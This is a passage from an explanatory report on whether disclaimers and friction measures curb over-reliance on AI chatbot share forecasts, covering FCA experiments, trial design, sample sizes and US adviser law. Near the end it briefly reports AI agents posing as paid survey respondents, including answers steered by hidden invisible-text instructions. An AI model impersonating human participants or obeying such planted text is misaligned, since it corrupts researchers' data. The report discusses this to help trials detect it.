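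The forecasts also need to cover different periods. The trial in *FinBench* contained 33 forecasts, but all were for three technology shares on a single day, so its developers treated it only as a test of their software. Two hundred independent monthly forecasts of one index would take almost 17 years to collect. Providers could get results sooner by testing a model on old data, as long as its forecasts can't draw on outcomes in its training data. Chen and colleagues removed company names for this reason, and Qin and Andriushchenko used only questions about events after the models' training data ended.

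Once a provider has such a record, it can correct the hedges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that models' 99% ranges for numerical estimates contained the right answer only 65% of the time. Adjusting the ranges according to past errors raised this to 99%. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small model on about 2,100 forecasting questions also reduced its calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Corrections based on past errors work only while future errors resemble them, which is least likely in a market crisis, when users most need an accurate range.

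## Measures that slow users down or help them check

An accurate range helps only those users who look at it and adjust their plans. Providers can also step in between the request for a forecast and the purchase by making users think first, giving them something to check, making them wait, or leaving out part of the forecast. Each of these measures inconveniences people who would have decided well anyway, even if it takes only a minute of their time.

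### Making users think before they see the forecast

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person's habit of accepting an answer and makes them reason about it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A chatbot could ask "What do you think these shares will be worth at the end of March?" before showing its own forecast.

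*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions, which are steps that prompt users to think before accepting an AI recommendation, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes. A provider that adds such a step may therefore lose users to chatbots without one. The steps also helped most among people with a high need for cognition (a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking), so someone who buys shares on impulse may benefit less.

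Writing down a forecast first does not stop people from following the AI. The Korean pension savers had entered their own portfolios first, and they still moved 41% of the way to the AI's recommendation on average, though they might have followed it even more closely otherwise. Suppose the user in the battery example first writes down £8.20, then moves 41% of the way to the middle of the chatbot's range:

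£8.20 + 0.41 × (£9.50 − £8.20) ≈ £8.73

The user would still expect a gain of about 9% in three months, which is plenty of reason to buy.

People may also stick with their own poor first answer, as some overconfident Korean savers seem to have done. This would be expensive for someone whose chatbot had correctly told them to start a pension.

Asking users about their plans, such as how much they could afford to lose, might work better than asking them to predict a share price, though none of these experiments tested such a question. Few people have any basis for predicting a price, but most can say how much they could afford to lose. If a user has just typed £500, a suggestion to invest £3,000 in one company should stand out.

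### Source links and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and source links help people spot wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. The table gives the share of questions that people then answered correctly.

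| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Without links, agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. The chatbot's reasons for expecting the battery shares to rise might therefore persuade users without helping them judge the forecast.

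Links reduced agreement with wrong answers but not with right ones. They seem to have increased agreement with right answers, although that rise could be due to chance. In this experiment, links helped people whatever the AI's accuracy, but explanations involved a trade-off. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised the share of correct responses by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *s* of its answers, the explanation helps when

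6.5 × *s* > 8.7 × (1 − *s*)

which means when *s* is above about 57%. A good chatbot easily exceeds that on factual questions, but the answers to simple share questions in the Spanish regulator's test fell just short of it.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may account for only part of this difference. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on questions where they clicked and 1.1 minutes where they did not. Most people who clicked still accepted the AI's wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

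Links can also reassure people who never open them. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is. For a price target, the most useful link might lead to the chatbot's similar past forecasts, because users can't check a future share price on a web page.

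Contradictions in an explanation helped some people notice that the answer was wrong. One AI response contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

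Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions. A chatbot might call the battery shares cheap at 40 times annual profits, then mention that similar companies trade at 15 times. Highlighting both figures would give the user a specific reason to doubt the answer. Such highlights would rarely distract someone reading a sound answer, but the method wouldn't help with a forecast that is consistent but wrong.

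### Waiting periods and questions for high-risk investments

Friction means steps that delay a decision or make the user think before acting. British rules require several such steps for high-risk investments, including crowdfunded shares and peer-to-peer loans. The FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022) requires people investing with a firm for the first time to wait at least 24 hours between asking to invest and seeing an offer they can accept. The firm must also show them a warning that addresses them by name and asks how they would feel if they lost the money. It must then assess whether the investment is appropriate for them, and people who keep failing must wait a day before trying again.

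These rules don't cover mainstream investments such as shares in a large listed company, but an investment app could copy the steps. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) summarises three online experiments in which the FCA tested some of them. The first replaced the usual small print, "your capital is at risk", with prominent warnings that people could lose all their money. More participants understood the risks, and fewer said they would recommend the investment to a friend. However, the FCA also found that the new warnings made ordinary shares seem less risky. A red warning on the battery forecast could similarly make a forecast for gold look safer.

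In the second experiment in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (Farghly, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), about 4,000 people went through a mock crowdfunding website. Short questions and answers about the main risks raised the chance of answering a comprehension question correctly by 8.3 percentage points. Making people tick boxes, or type in how much they were prepared to lose, led to no detectable further improvement.

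Adding a pop-up that addressed people by name increased the gain to 14.1 points. Farghly and colleagues attribute almost all of the pop-up's advantage to its prominent button for further information, not to the interruption. On the original site, 12% of people opened this information, compared with about 59% with the pop-up.

Tick boxes made people less likely to open the further information than they were with the questions and answers alone. Farghly and colleagues suspect people tick such boxes out of habit and ignore the rest of the screen. Making chatbot users tick a box that says "I understand that this forecast may be wrong" might therefore distract them from a more useful warning beside it.

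The pop-up version lowered the likelihood of recommending the investment by only about a tenth, but it cut the average amount people recommended investing by £597, or 26.5%. No money was at stake, so these figures may not match what people would do with their savings. They suggest that researchers who record only whether people invest could miss a fall in how much they invest.

### Asking for evidence and adding a delay

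In the third experiment, the FCA's *To certify or not to certify* (2022), participants had to certify that they were wealthy or experienced enough to see a risky property bond. A survey of similar people suggested that about 16% would qualify, but more than half of the participants certified under the existing process. The researchers then added steps one at a time, so each row in the table includes all the steps above it.

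| Step added | Fall in the share who certified, compared with the existing process |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no boxes for each criterion | 5.2 points |
| A box for typing in evidence, such as their income | 18.8 points |
| Simpler text | 18.3 points |
| A delay of 15 seconds | 19.2 points |
| A page of risks to accept | 16.0 points |

The request for evidence made the largest difference, possibly because people were less willing to type a false income than to tick a false box. But in every version, at least a third of participants still certified, about twice as many as should have. Replacing the label "high net worth" with "no protection" raised certification by 3.7 percentage points. The FCA could not say why, but suggests people may have found it easier to recognise that they did not have a high net worth when the label used those words.

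Part of the fall came from people giving up. The FCA counted everyone who dropped out as not having certified, and 23% of participants dropped out when the site asked for evidence, compared with 7.5% under the existing process. Among those who finished, the share who certified was therefore about

52.5 / 92.5 ≈ 57% under the existing process

33.7 / 77 ≈ 44% with the request for evidence

which is a fall of 13 points instead of 18.8. The researchers could not tell whether those who left were ineligible or simply annoyed.

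The 15-second delay brought no significant further fall, but this is weak evidence about a day-long wait. Better evidence comes from guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell to top up the payout if an insurer writes off the car. In 2015 the FCA made dealers give buyers more information and wait two clear days before completing the sale. According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, shopping around more than doubled. Asset Finance International reports that the FCA estimated sales were 16–23% lower than they would otherwise have been.

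These were real purchases, but the new information may have caused part of the effect, and some dealers stopped selling the insurance. Car buyers could use the two days to compare similar policies, while someone who has just read a forecast for battery shares might spend a similar delay reading other people's optimistic posts about them.

The FCA argues that a pause before a purchase works better than a right to cancel afterwards, because people tend to value things more once they own them. Few customers had cancelled their GAP insurance before the rule. Still, half of the 56 responses to the proposed 24-hour wait opposed it. Investment firms feared that customers would give up on suitable investments, miss time-limited offers, or stay with their existing firm to avoid waiting again.

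The day itself costs investors little. If the battery shares rose steadily from £8 to £9 over three months, or about 63 trading days, the £3,000 investment would gain £375, and a day's delay would forgo about £6 of that. With £5,000 in an index fund earning 6% a year, a day's delay costs about 82p. The serious cost falls on people who never come back. If the delay leads someone to leave that £5,000 in an account without interest for 20 years, they lose

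£5,000 × 1.06²⁰ − £5,000 ≈ £11,000

in growth. A provider that imposes the same wait on every suggestion could therefore do more harm than good, while one that imposes it only on large purchases of a single share would avoid most of this cost.

Firms can also design a pause in ways that weaken it. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* found that all the firms it reviewed applied the 24-hour wait. But some did not explain it clearly, or made the option to leave less prominent than the option to proceed, as the law firm Ashurst reports. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, can't delay a purchase that the user makes through a separate broker.

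None of the FCA's three experiments tested the appropriateness assessment. A chatbot could ask a similar question about its own plan, such as what the user's £3,000 would be worth if the price fell to £7. The answer would show whether the user understood the possible loss, unless it came from another chatbot.

### Training against scams and warnings in the browser

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) compares advance training in recognising bad offers with a browser warning that marks an offer when people see it. In the experiment, run for the Ontario Securities Commission, 2,010 Canadian residents divided a simulated $10,000 among six investments on a mock social media feed. Three of the investments were scams that the researchers had made more convincing with AI tools. People put 22% more money into these than into cruder versions of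 the same scams.

One group first saw a post with an example of a scam and a list of common signs, a technique called inoculation, which reduced the amount they invested in scams by 10%. Another group saw warnings from a simulated browser plug-in, with an estimated probability that the offer was a scam, and this reduced the amount by 31%. By these figures, the plug-in cut the share of money going to scams from about 55% to 38%. More than a third of the money still went to offers with a fraud warning, although participants could have put everything into the three legitimate investments.

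The plug-in also flagged one of the legitimate investments. That investment received roughly $900, estimated by subtracting the amounts that went to scams and to the other two legitimate investments, which had no warning and received $5,261 between them. People may have found the flagged investment less attractive anyway, but the Behavioural Insights Team expects false warnings to deter people from sound investments. Medium-risk warnings seemed to put people off about as much as high-risk ones, so a milder label may not reduce the effect of a false warning.

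Training avoids false warnings on particular investments, but people have to remember it. Participants in this experiment saw the list of signs just before they invested. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an American study in which videos about scammers' techniques reduced willingness to invest in frauds by 44%. The effect faded over six months, but a second round of training strengthened it. People with more financial knowledge benefited more from such education, even though people with less are more vulnerable.

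Neither measure would necessarily help with a poor AI market forecast that isn't a scam. Scams often include promises of guaranteed returns or pressure to act quickly, and the battery forecast has neither. A plug-in could easily flag the word "guaranteed", but to flag unsound forecasts it would have to judge them better than the chatbot that wrote them.

A warning can still help after the first payment. The government of Western Australia wrote to people whose money transfers suggested they were victims of a scam. Of the recipients who had sent money, 73% stopped and another 13% sent less, though some would probably have stopped anyway. In the battery example, a broker could contact the user after they invested the first £3,000 and before they invested the other £2,000.

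### Withholding the forecast or replacing it

The closest evidence on chatbots that decline to give a price target comes from the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which one group saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer. If 80% of the advice on the jars were good, withholding the answer would reduce good decisions about contradictory advice from about 72 to 47 in every 100, because people followed good advice much less often without the answer. On the logic questions, good decisions would fall only from about 62 to 59.

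Leaving out a useful number can do considerable harm. A chatbot has more reason to refuse a casual user's request for a three-month share forecast, which has no proven value, than a question about how much to keep in an emergency fund. Refusing to give the forecast may achieve little, though, if the chatbot still calls the shares a strong buy. The user can also ask another chatbot or a social media influencer who is willing to give one.

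A chatbot could instead give a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Ideally, this would come from counting past results for comparable shares. As a rough illustration, suppose shares like the battery maker's return an average of 1.5% over three months, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If returns are normally distributed, the probability of a rise of at least 12.5%, from £8 to £9 or more, is about 29%, because 12.5% is 0.55 standard deviations above the average. The probability of a fall of at least 12.5%, to £7 or less, is about 24%.

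These figures also imply that the chatbot's plan to sell at £7 would force a sale at a loss roughly half the time. A share that touches £7 during the three months is about as likely to end above that price as below it, so the chance of touching £7 is about twice the chance of ending there or lower. A user who expected the shares to "probably" reach £9 might reconsider the plan on learning this.

A base rate leaves out any information the chatbot has about the particular company, though this may matter little for casual share picks. Like a range, a base rate must cover the period for which the user plans to invest.

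Referring the user to a human adviser brings in someone who can ask about debts, income and plans. Many chatbots already recommend professionals routinely, so the suggestion can become boilerplate. Cost is another obstacle, since a £500 fee would take a tenth of the user's £5,000. Referral also helps only if the adviser gives better advice, because people may not examine a human's advice more critically. The savings-bank customers, for example, followed identical advice more when a banker was involved.

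### Which failure each measure addresses

A warning may not change a decision because users fail to notice it, understand it, check the forecast or act on their doubts. The table gives the main failure each measure addresses and its drawback for users who would have decided well without it.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost to users who would have decided well |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the user's own forecast first | Not checked | Extra effort, and a risk of clinging to a poor first answer |
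| Source links | Not checked | About a minute per question for those who open them |
| Highlighted contradictions | Not noticed | Little, unless the highlighting is wrong |
| Personalised pop-up with a prominent information button | Not noticed | An interruption |
| Short questions and answers about risks | Not understood | Reading time |
| Appropriateness questions | Not understood | Delay or exclusion after a wrong answer |
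| Cooling-off period | Not acted on | A small delay, but a large loss for anyone who gives up on a sound investment |
| Training against scams | Not understood | Time, with repeats as the effect fades |
| Browser warning | Not noticed | Missed investments after false warnings |
| Base rate in place of a price target | Not understood | Loss of any useful information about the company |
| Declining to give a forecast | Not acted on | Loss of sound recommendations |
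| Referral to a human adviser | Not checked | Fees and delay |

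## Testing a disclaimer before relying on it

Few of these measures have been tried on AI market forecasts, so a provider that wants to know whether its disclaimer works has to run a trial. In a randomised trial, a computer randomly assigns each user to one version of the product, and the provider compares what the groups do. The groups are alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the version is probably the cause. The provider should fix the whole design, including the rule for keeping or dropping the disclaimer, before it sees any results. Otherwise it can pick whichever outcome looks best.

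### The behaviour and the versions to compare

The provider should first write down a specific change it wants in users' behaviour, such as "fewer users buy a share within seven days of receiving an unsound recommendation to buy it". A goal like "users should be more aware of the risks" is too vague to test. The provider should also write down what ought to stay the same, such as the proportion of users who follow a sound suggestion to start a pension.

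A broker's app can record purchases directly, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot usually can't see what its users buy. It would have to recruit people who agree to share their account records, or run the trial on a simulated trading page.

Four versions are enough to separate the main questions. With the battery forecast from the earlier example, they might look like this.

| Version | What accompanies the forecast |
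|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing |
| Boilerplate | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Specific wording | "If the price falls to £7, the £3,000 you invest now will be worth £2,625." |
| Specific wording with friction | The same sentence, plus a question to answer before buying: "How much of this money could you afford to lose?" |

Comparing each row with the one above it shows the effect of adding a notice, changing its wording or adding friction, as long as the notices have the same type and position. A common weakness is leaving out the top row, which has no notice. *Choosing wisely* (Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2020) compared the old warning "Capital at risk" with a new one stating that investors could lose all their money. People understood the risks better with the new warning, but comparing two warnings can't show whether either is better than none.

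A provider that isn't allowed to remove its notice can include the top row only in a simulation. It may have more freedom over the wording. According to the FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments*, British firms can write their own risk statements for such products and should test their communications where appropriate.

The computer should assign each user to see the disclaimer on every forecast or on none. If a user saw it on only some forecasts, the ones without it could seem more reliable, which is called the implied truth effect.

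### Why investment returns are a poor outcome

The obvious way to judge a disclaimer is to check whether users who saw it made more money. Suppose the battery shares would return, on average, 1 percentage point a month less than a savings account, and the disclaimer stops 5 in every 100 users from buying them. The average benefit per user is then 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 percentage points a month.

The earlier example used an assumed standard deviation of 20 points over three months for shares like these, or about 20/√3 ≈ 11.5 points over one month. In a month one standard deviation above or below average, the shares would finish 10.5 points ahead of the savings account or 12.5 points behind it. The disclaimer would then appear to have lowered users' returns by 0.53 points or raised them by 0.63. A disclaimer that helps users on average would appear to have harmed them in nearly half of all months.

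Recruiting more users doesn't solve this, because they would all be buying the same shares at the same prices. Only more months would help. For the average difference to reach twice its standard error, the trial would need about

(2 × 11.5 / 1)² ≈ 530 months

or 44 years.

The provider should instead count how often users follow recommendations whose quality it knows before anyone acts on them. Greubel and colleagues did this with two funds, one of which was better whatever the market did. A provider could also recommend a single volatile share to an invented user who needs the money next month, which is plainly unsuitable, or plant an error in the forecast, such as using another company's profits.

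Planting bad advice is acceptable in a simulation but not where people are investing their own savings. In a live product, reviewers could grade real recommendations against a list of faults, such as relying on an out-of-date price. They should grade each recommendation before the asset's price has moved and without knowing which version the user saw.

### Counting sound and unsound recommendations separately

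*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, points out that how often users agree with an AI does not show whether its advice improved or worsened their decisions. The trial should therefore measure separately how often users follow sound and unsound recommendations.

How often users reject an AI's advice doesn't show how well they tell good advice from bad. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of the rejected advice was correct. The table compares two versions of the interface.

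| | Version 1 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed incorrect advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Gap between the two | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Good decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

A researcher who looked only at incorrect advice would have chosen version 1, which led to fewer good decisions. The gap between how often people followed correct and incorrect advice hardly differs between the two versions, so neither made people much better at telling good advice from bad. People followed more of both kinds of advice in version 4.

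### How many users the trial needs

The sample size depends on the smallest change the provider wants to be able to detect. If *p*₁ is the follow rate without the disclaimer and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of users for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This adapts a general formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* to percentages. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the disclaimer has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. For a fall in the follow rate from 50% to 45%, the calculation is

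7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

and for a fall to 40% it is

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many users. Testing the four versions above also involves three comparisons between neighbouring rows, which makes a false alarm more likely than a single comparison would. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% limit by three, which replaces 1.96 with about 2.39.

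| Fall in the follow rate | Users per version, one comparison | Users per version, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 510 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 | 2,080 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 | 13,000 |

These numbers cover only users who receive an unsound recommendation, and the provider needs about the same number who receive a sound one. Detecting 5-point falls with four versions would therefore take roughly 16,600 users in total if each made one decision.

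Observing several decisions by each user reduces the number of users needed, but not in proportion to the number of decisions, because a user who trusts one prediction tends to trust others. The earlier formula for chatbots with similar errors applies here. If the correlation between one user's decisions is 0.3, ten decisions provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 independent ones. The provider would then need about 580 users instead of 1,560 for each version in a single comparison.

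If only a third of users ever ask for a forecast but the analysis includes everyone, a 5-point effect shrinks to about 1.7 points, and the trial needs roughly nine times as many people to detect it. The provider can avoid this by assigning users to a version when they first ask for a forecast.

Trials with real customers are often far smaller. The savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues had 137 customers, according to HEC Paris. A trial of that size, with two equal groups and one decision per customer, would have 80% power only for effects of about 24 percentage points or more. Yang and colleagues partly made up for this by recording ten decisions from each customer.

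### Running it long enough

A trial that ends after one session can't detect habituation. A forecasting trial should last until many users have seen the notice about 70 times, roughly the number of warnings in the phone-app experiment by Vance and colleagues. For an occasional investor, this could take months.

The provider should then compare the versions at the same number of viewings. Suppose the disclaimer lowers the follow rate by 8 points over the first ten forecasts but by only 1 point from the sixty-first to the seventieth. A provider that looked only at the overall average of 4 points would not see that the disclaimer had almost stopped working. Comparing heavy users with light users would not show this reliably either, because people who request 70 forecasts probably differ in other ways from people who request five.

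The provider also has to avoid ending the test as soon as the results look good. If it checks every week for five weeks and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

### The FCA's trial of AI-written guidance

FCA staff followed many of these steps in a trial of AI-written guidance about savings, though it involved no disclaimer or market forecast. In the trial, reported in *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), 9,305 UK adults chose a savings account for a fictional person who could save £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice among the four types of account was a regular saver.

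One randomly chosen group had a page of questions and answers written by people. Another had the same page and could also open a chatbot, and the last group had only the chatbot. A language model wrote the chatbot's text, but the researchers selected it in advance, and participants could only click on three set questions.

| | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
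| Average score on questions about savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Opened the chatbot | Not available | 58% | 74% |
| Dropped out | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The chatbot would have looked almost harmless if the researchers had tested only understanding. Measuring only attitudes would have been even more misleading, since people in the chatbot groups were more likely to say they would consider using a chatbot for financial decisions.

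Ahmed and colleagues consulted policy staff and academics and decided beforehand that 3.8 percentage points was the smallest difference that would matter. They calculated that they needed 3,300 people per group and recruited about 3,100. They also kept dropouts in the analysis and counted their missing answers as wrong, so that a version could not score higher just because struggling participants had left.

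That choice made little difference here because few people dropped out, but it could matter a lot in a trial with friction. Suppose 40% of users follow an unsound forecast, 37% reject it, and 23% leave before deciding, the same share that left the FCA's certification test when participants were asked for evidence. Some of those who left may have bought the shares elsewhere, so the real follow rate could be between 40% and 63%. The provider should report both ends of this range.

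The main weakness of the trial is that the chatbot differed from the page in both wording and presentation. Ahmed and colleagues therefore can't say which difference led people to make worse choices, though they suspect the chatbot's larger blocks of text may have contributed. A disclaimer trial should not change the forecast itself.

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. To find out whether this explained the poor result, Ahmed and colleagues looked at people who had clicked on at least one follow-up question. Only 40% of them chose correctly, still below the page group's 49%. This comparison is weak because people decided for themselves whether to click. A rough calculation supports the same conclusion, however. If the 26% who saw nothing had guessed among the four accounts, and everyone else had done as well as the page group, the result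 would have been

0.26 × 25% + 0.74 × 49% ≈ 43%

which is still well above the actual 37%.

The trial also took place in a single sitting on desktop and laptop computers, so it can't show how people use a chatbot on their phones over several weeks.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A small trial can easily miss an effect that matters. Suppose 50 of 100 users follow an unsound forecast without a disclaimer and 45 of 100 follow it with one. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 9. If the disclaimer really lowers the rate by 5 points, a trial of this size will miss the effect about nine times in ten, so the provider can't conclude from a non-significant result that the disclaimer fails.

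Lakens explains in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because results vary by chance around the true value. An equivalence test instead checks whether the effect is smaller than the smallest one that would matter. Lakens (2016) recommends using two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice, the provider calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies within the chosen limits.

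The FCA's figures allow such a test. People with the page and the chatbot chose the right account 1 point less often than people with the page alone. The standard error is about 1.27 points, so the 90% interval is

−1 ± 1.645 × 1.27 ≈ −3.1 to +1.1 points

All of this lies within 3.8 points of zero. By the standard that Ahmed and colleagues had set in advance, adding the chatbot to the page made too little difference to matter. With a limit of 2 points, the result would have been inconclusive, so the provider must choose the limit before it sees the data.

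Equivalence tests need large samples. If the disclaimer has no effect and the follow rate is 50%, an 80% chance of showing that any effect is under 3 points takes about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,760

users per version. That is three times as many as it takes to detect a 5-point fall.

### How a test can mislead

Even a large trial can produce a wrong result if participants behave differently from real users or the provider measures the wrong thing. The provider can detect most of these problems by checking the data or the trial's design.

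| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Self-reported influence | People report an influence even without a disclaimer, as in Todkar's pilot, or their intentions change but their choices don't |
| Hypothetical money | Participants take much larger risks than real customers do, or the effect changes when they can lose part of a bonus |
| A single exposure | The trial ends after one viewing, or the effect is smaller at later viewings |
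| Attentive paid participants | They spend longer on the notice than real users do, and many more of them remember it |
| AI agents posing as participants | Typing is unusually fast or even, or answers follow instructions hidden in invisible text |
| Uneven dropout | More people leave one version than another |

A recent test of British risk warnings had several of these problems. The Wisdom Council (2026) showed 1,010 savers and investors a standard "capital at risk" warning, then one of three alternatives. One alternative stated that money invested for more than five years has historically grown more than cash savings, but that investments can also fall. After reading it, 30% agreed they would start investing, compared with 23% after the standard warning.

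Participants did not have to invest anything, and they all saw the standard warning first, which may have influenced their answers. When asked to choose between the two warnings, they split evenly. Simmons & Simmons' *Landmark IA Review calls for overhaul of investment risk warnings* nevertheless reports that the testing found such statements "more effective" than boilerplate. They may be, but the test measured only what participants thought of the wording and what they expected to do.

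AI agents that take surveys for money are now also a problem for online trials, and its size depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran five detection tests on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, funded by Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies. That study also found Mechanical Turk much worse, at about 16%.

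If 20% of the respondents in every group are AI agents unaffected by the disclaimer, a 5-point effect on people will look like 4 points, and the trial will need about 2,440 respondents per version instead of 1,560 to detect it. Agents that read the disclaimer in full and follow it would make it look more effective than it is for people.

Human participants may use AI too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question. Real investors may also paste a forecast into a second chatbot, so a provider shouldn't automatically exclude every participant who does this. It should record how often participants do it and compare that rate with the rate among its own users.

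### A rule for keeping, changing or dropping the disclaimer

Isager and Fitzgerald describe three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is clearly below, within or above limits chosen in advance. The sample rule below adapts this method, using a fall of 3 percentage points in the follow rate as the limit. "Clearly" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on that side of the limit. A rise in the follow rate counts as a fall of less than 3 points.

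| Fall in following unsound recommendations | Fall in following sound recommendations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly more than 3 points | Clearly less than 3 points | Keep the disclaimer |
| Clearly more than 3 points | Clearly more than 3 points | Change it so that it appears mainly with forecasts that fail a check, and test again |
| Clearly less than 3 points | Clearly less than 3 points | Change the wording or add friction, and drop it if the new version does no better |
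| Clearly less than 3 points | Clearly more than 3 points | Drop it |
| Either interval includes 3 points | | Run a larger trial before deciding |

Suppose a provider tests a disclaimer on unsound recommendations, with 4,800 users who see it and 4,800 who don't, and runs the same test on sound recommendations with another 9,600 users. The disclaimer lowers the share of users who follow unsound recommendations from 50% to 43%, with a confidence interval for the fall of 5 to 9 points. It lowers the share who follow sound ones from 70% to 69%, with a confidence interval from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 2.8. The provider should keep this disclaimer because it deters users from following unsound recommendations much more than sound ones.

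If the rate for sound recommendations had fallen to 64% instead, the disclaimer would improve decisions overall only where fewer than 7 / (7 + 6) ≈ 54% of recommendations are sound. If its unsound recommendations are especially expensive to follow, the provider could accept a higher percentage while it works on a more selective disclaimer.

The decision applies only to the product in the trial. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their results are highly specific to their setting and that seemingly minor changes can affect which product people choose. The provider should therefore repeat the trial after a major change to the model, the wording or the screen. It may have legal reasons to keep a notice that failed the trial, but it should not count that notice as protection for users.

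## What a disclaimer does to legal liability

A disclaimer that does not change what users do may still affect who pays when a forecast goes wrong. Suppose the chatbot in the battery example quotes the profits of another company with a similar name, and the user spends £3,000 on 375 shares at £8. A month later the battery maker reports profits much lower than the chatbot's figure, and the price drops overnight to £4. The user cannot sell at £7 as planned, gets £1,500 for the shares and asks the provider for the other £1,500. The provider replies that the chatbot's answer began with "This is information, not financial advice."

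A disclaimer could help the provider in three ways. It could keep the provider outside the rules for financial advisers, or defeat a claim for a careless statement by showing that the user had no good reason to rely on the forecast. Together with the terms of use, it could also limit damages by contract. The provider may succeed on one of these points and fail on another. No court appears to have decided such a claim against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, so the closest cases involve newsletters, bank references, a petrol station and an airline.

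### Advisers and publishers in the United States

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others, for compensation, whether to buy or sell securities. It excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

The Supreme Court explained this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of crimes that included taking a client's money. Lowe went on publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Court decided that he didn't need to register, because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, which wasn't tailored to anyone's portfolio or needs. It contrasted this with the advice given in a personal relationship between an adviser and a client.

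A chatbot that publishes the same list of ten shares for everyone resembles Lowe's newsletter. The battery answer does not, since it tells one person how to invest their own savings. The provider could still argue that it is not in the business of advising on securities, because it sells a general-purpose tool and users don't pay specifically for investment advice. No court has settled how these arguments apply to chatbots. Saying that the output is not advice has little bearing on them, because they depend on what the provider does.

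Even if a court treated the provider as an unregistered adviser, the user would gain little under the Investment Advisers Act. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that clients can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice, but can't recover investment losses. An American user who had paid $20 a month for three months could get back at most $60. The SEC could impose much larger penalties, but these might not compensate the user.

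### The boundary of regulated advice in Britain

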